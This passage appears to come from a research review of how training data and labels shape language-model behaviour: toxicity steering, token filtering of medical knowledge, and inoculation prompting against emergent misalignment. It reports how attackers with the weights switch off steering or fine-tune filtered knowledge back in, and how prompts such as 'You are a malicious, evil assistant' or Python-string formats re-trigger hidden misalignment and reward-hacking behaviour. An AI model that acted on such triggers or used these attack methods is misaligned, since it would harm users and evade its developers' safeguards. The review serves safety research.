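Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the model trained on clean data, but with weak steering it was much less toxic, at almost the same loss. With heavier steering, at losses of 2.85 and 2.88, it did better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts. When 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered model trained on clean data.

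The last row shows results for a reward-conditioned model that was given the words "This is a non-toxic post" before each answer. The label more than halved toxicity on ToxiGen but barely changed it on RealToxicityPrompts, whose unfinished passages lend themselves to a toxic ending. A benign label may therefore be too weak to overcome a prompt that strongly suggests toxic text.

An attacker who has the weights can turn steering off. Without steering, automatically generated attack prompts succeeded 82% of the time against the 4chan model and 80% of the time against the clean one. With strong steering, the rates were 38.5% and 46%. The toxic data therefore helps a developer who keeps control of the model, but it gives little protection once the weights are public.

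The case for filtering is stronger when the developer wants to keep a capability out of the model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked medical tokens, and the researchers either replaced them with a placeholder or left them readable without training the model to predict them. With replacement, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents filtered out instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine.

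The knowledge was also harder to put back into the filtered models. An attacker fine-tuning a model on medical text needed about 13 times as much text after token replacement as after RMU, a leading method for removing knowledge from a finished model. This advantage fell to about 3 times when the model could still read the tokens as context but was not trained to write them. A developer could treat low-labelled text the same way, but the smaller advantage suggests that the model would still learn something from reading it.

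Token filtering did not make refusals harder to teach. After refusal training, the model trained with replaced tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused health questions and ordinary requests almost equally often. Rathi and Radford explain the apparent conflict with the toxicity results by saying that a model can recognise medicine by its unfamiliar words, whereas toxic text consists of familiar words used harmfully. Their filtered models were poor at telling one medical field from another, so a developer couldn't easily set different rules for each.

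Labelling therefore seems better for faults of manner, such as insults, which a model has to recognise to avoid. Filtering seems better for specialised knowledge that no user should obtain, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. The evidence for both comes from small models, and medicine may be easier to filter than dangerous skills that draw on many subjects.

### How far the modes stay apart

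The language experiment by Tan and colleagues is an example of inoculation prompting. A developer puts an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour before the training examples that show it, then removes the instruction at deployment. The instruction works like a low label written in words. Tan and colleagues suggest that it makes the behaviour less surprising to the model, so training changes the model's general habits less. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, found that instructions which elicit the behaviour more strongly before training leave less of it afterwards, which supports this explanation.

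The main test uses emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow fault makes it harmful in many other ways. A model trained to write insecure code, for example, may start praising Nazis. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three such datasets, and misalignment almost disappeared when the trained models were run without that instruction. But the models still gave harmful answers very occasionally, and some new instructions brought the behaviour back, including "You write secure code", which asks for the opposite of the fault.

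In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found similar leaks on three datasets. The original instruction restored the misalignment, and so did harmless or opposite instructions with a similar form. The leaks were smaller but still present when the training examples came from the model itself or included reasoning.

They also showed that text can act as a label when nobody has added one. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the format of the code examples. Deleting a reserved token would not remove cues like this, because they are part of the text.

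Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured how much a model's misaligned behaviour depends on the instruction used in training. They inoculated a 7-billion-parameter model on five sets of bad advice. It gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious instruction. The second figure can't be attributed entirely to training, because a model may obey such an instruction to some extent without any harmful training.

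An instruction's wording only partly predicted whether it would bring the behaviour back. Kwon and colleagues compared the activations that each instruction produced with those from the inoculated training examples. In the 7-billion-parameter model, similarity in activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the misalignment rate, compared with 0.67 for similarity in wording. In a second test, where the unwanted behaviour was writing in capitals, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for wording. A developer could use activations to choose which prompts to test first. These are correlations from one family of models, so they don't establish that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

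*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the instruction with a removable set of extra weights. The researchers first trained these weights to produce the unwanted behaviour, then kept them attached and frozen while training the rest of the change they wanted, and removed them before deployment. In three experiments where inoculation prompting left strong leaks, the basic version of this method added no detectable leaks. But it preserved less of the wanted behaviour, and the averages over all nine experiments had wide margins of error. A similar component might hold the low mode of a reward-conditioned model, so that a developer could publish the model without that component, but this would need to be tested separately.

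Partial separation can still be useful. Riché and colleagues cite a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) that, in production reinforcement learning, inoculation prompting reduced misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90%. But most of these tests used short fine-tuning runs with instructions in ordinary words. Reserved tokens that a model sees throughout pretraining might keep the modes more separate, or might let behavior leak between them in other ways.

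### A checklist for release

1. Filter out knowledge that no user should obtain before training, and don't rely on a low label to contain it.
2. Use reserved tokens for labels. Check that text from users, documents and tools can't produce them, including when someone types their written names.
3. Test the model under every label and with no label. Measure harmful output and capability separately.
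4. Test prompts that resemble the low label or its training text, including opposites, quotations, similar formats and labels inside retrieved documents.
5. Repeat the tests after any further training, even on harmless data.
6. Before publishing weights, assume that users can request every label. Fine-tune a copy on low-scoring text, and record how little it takes to restore the unwanted behaviour.
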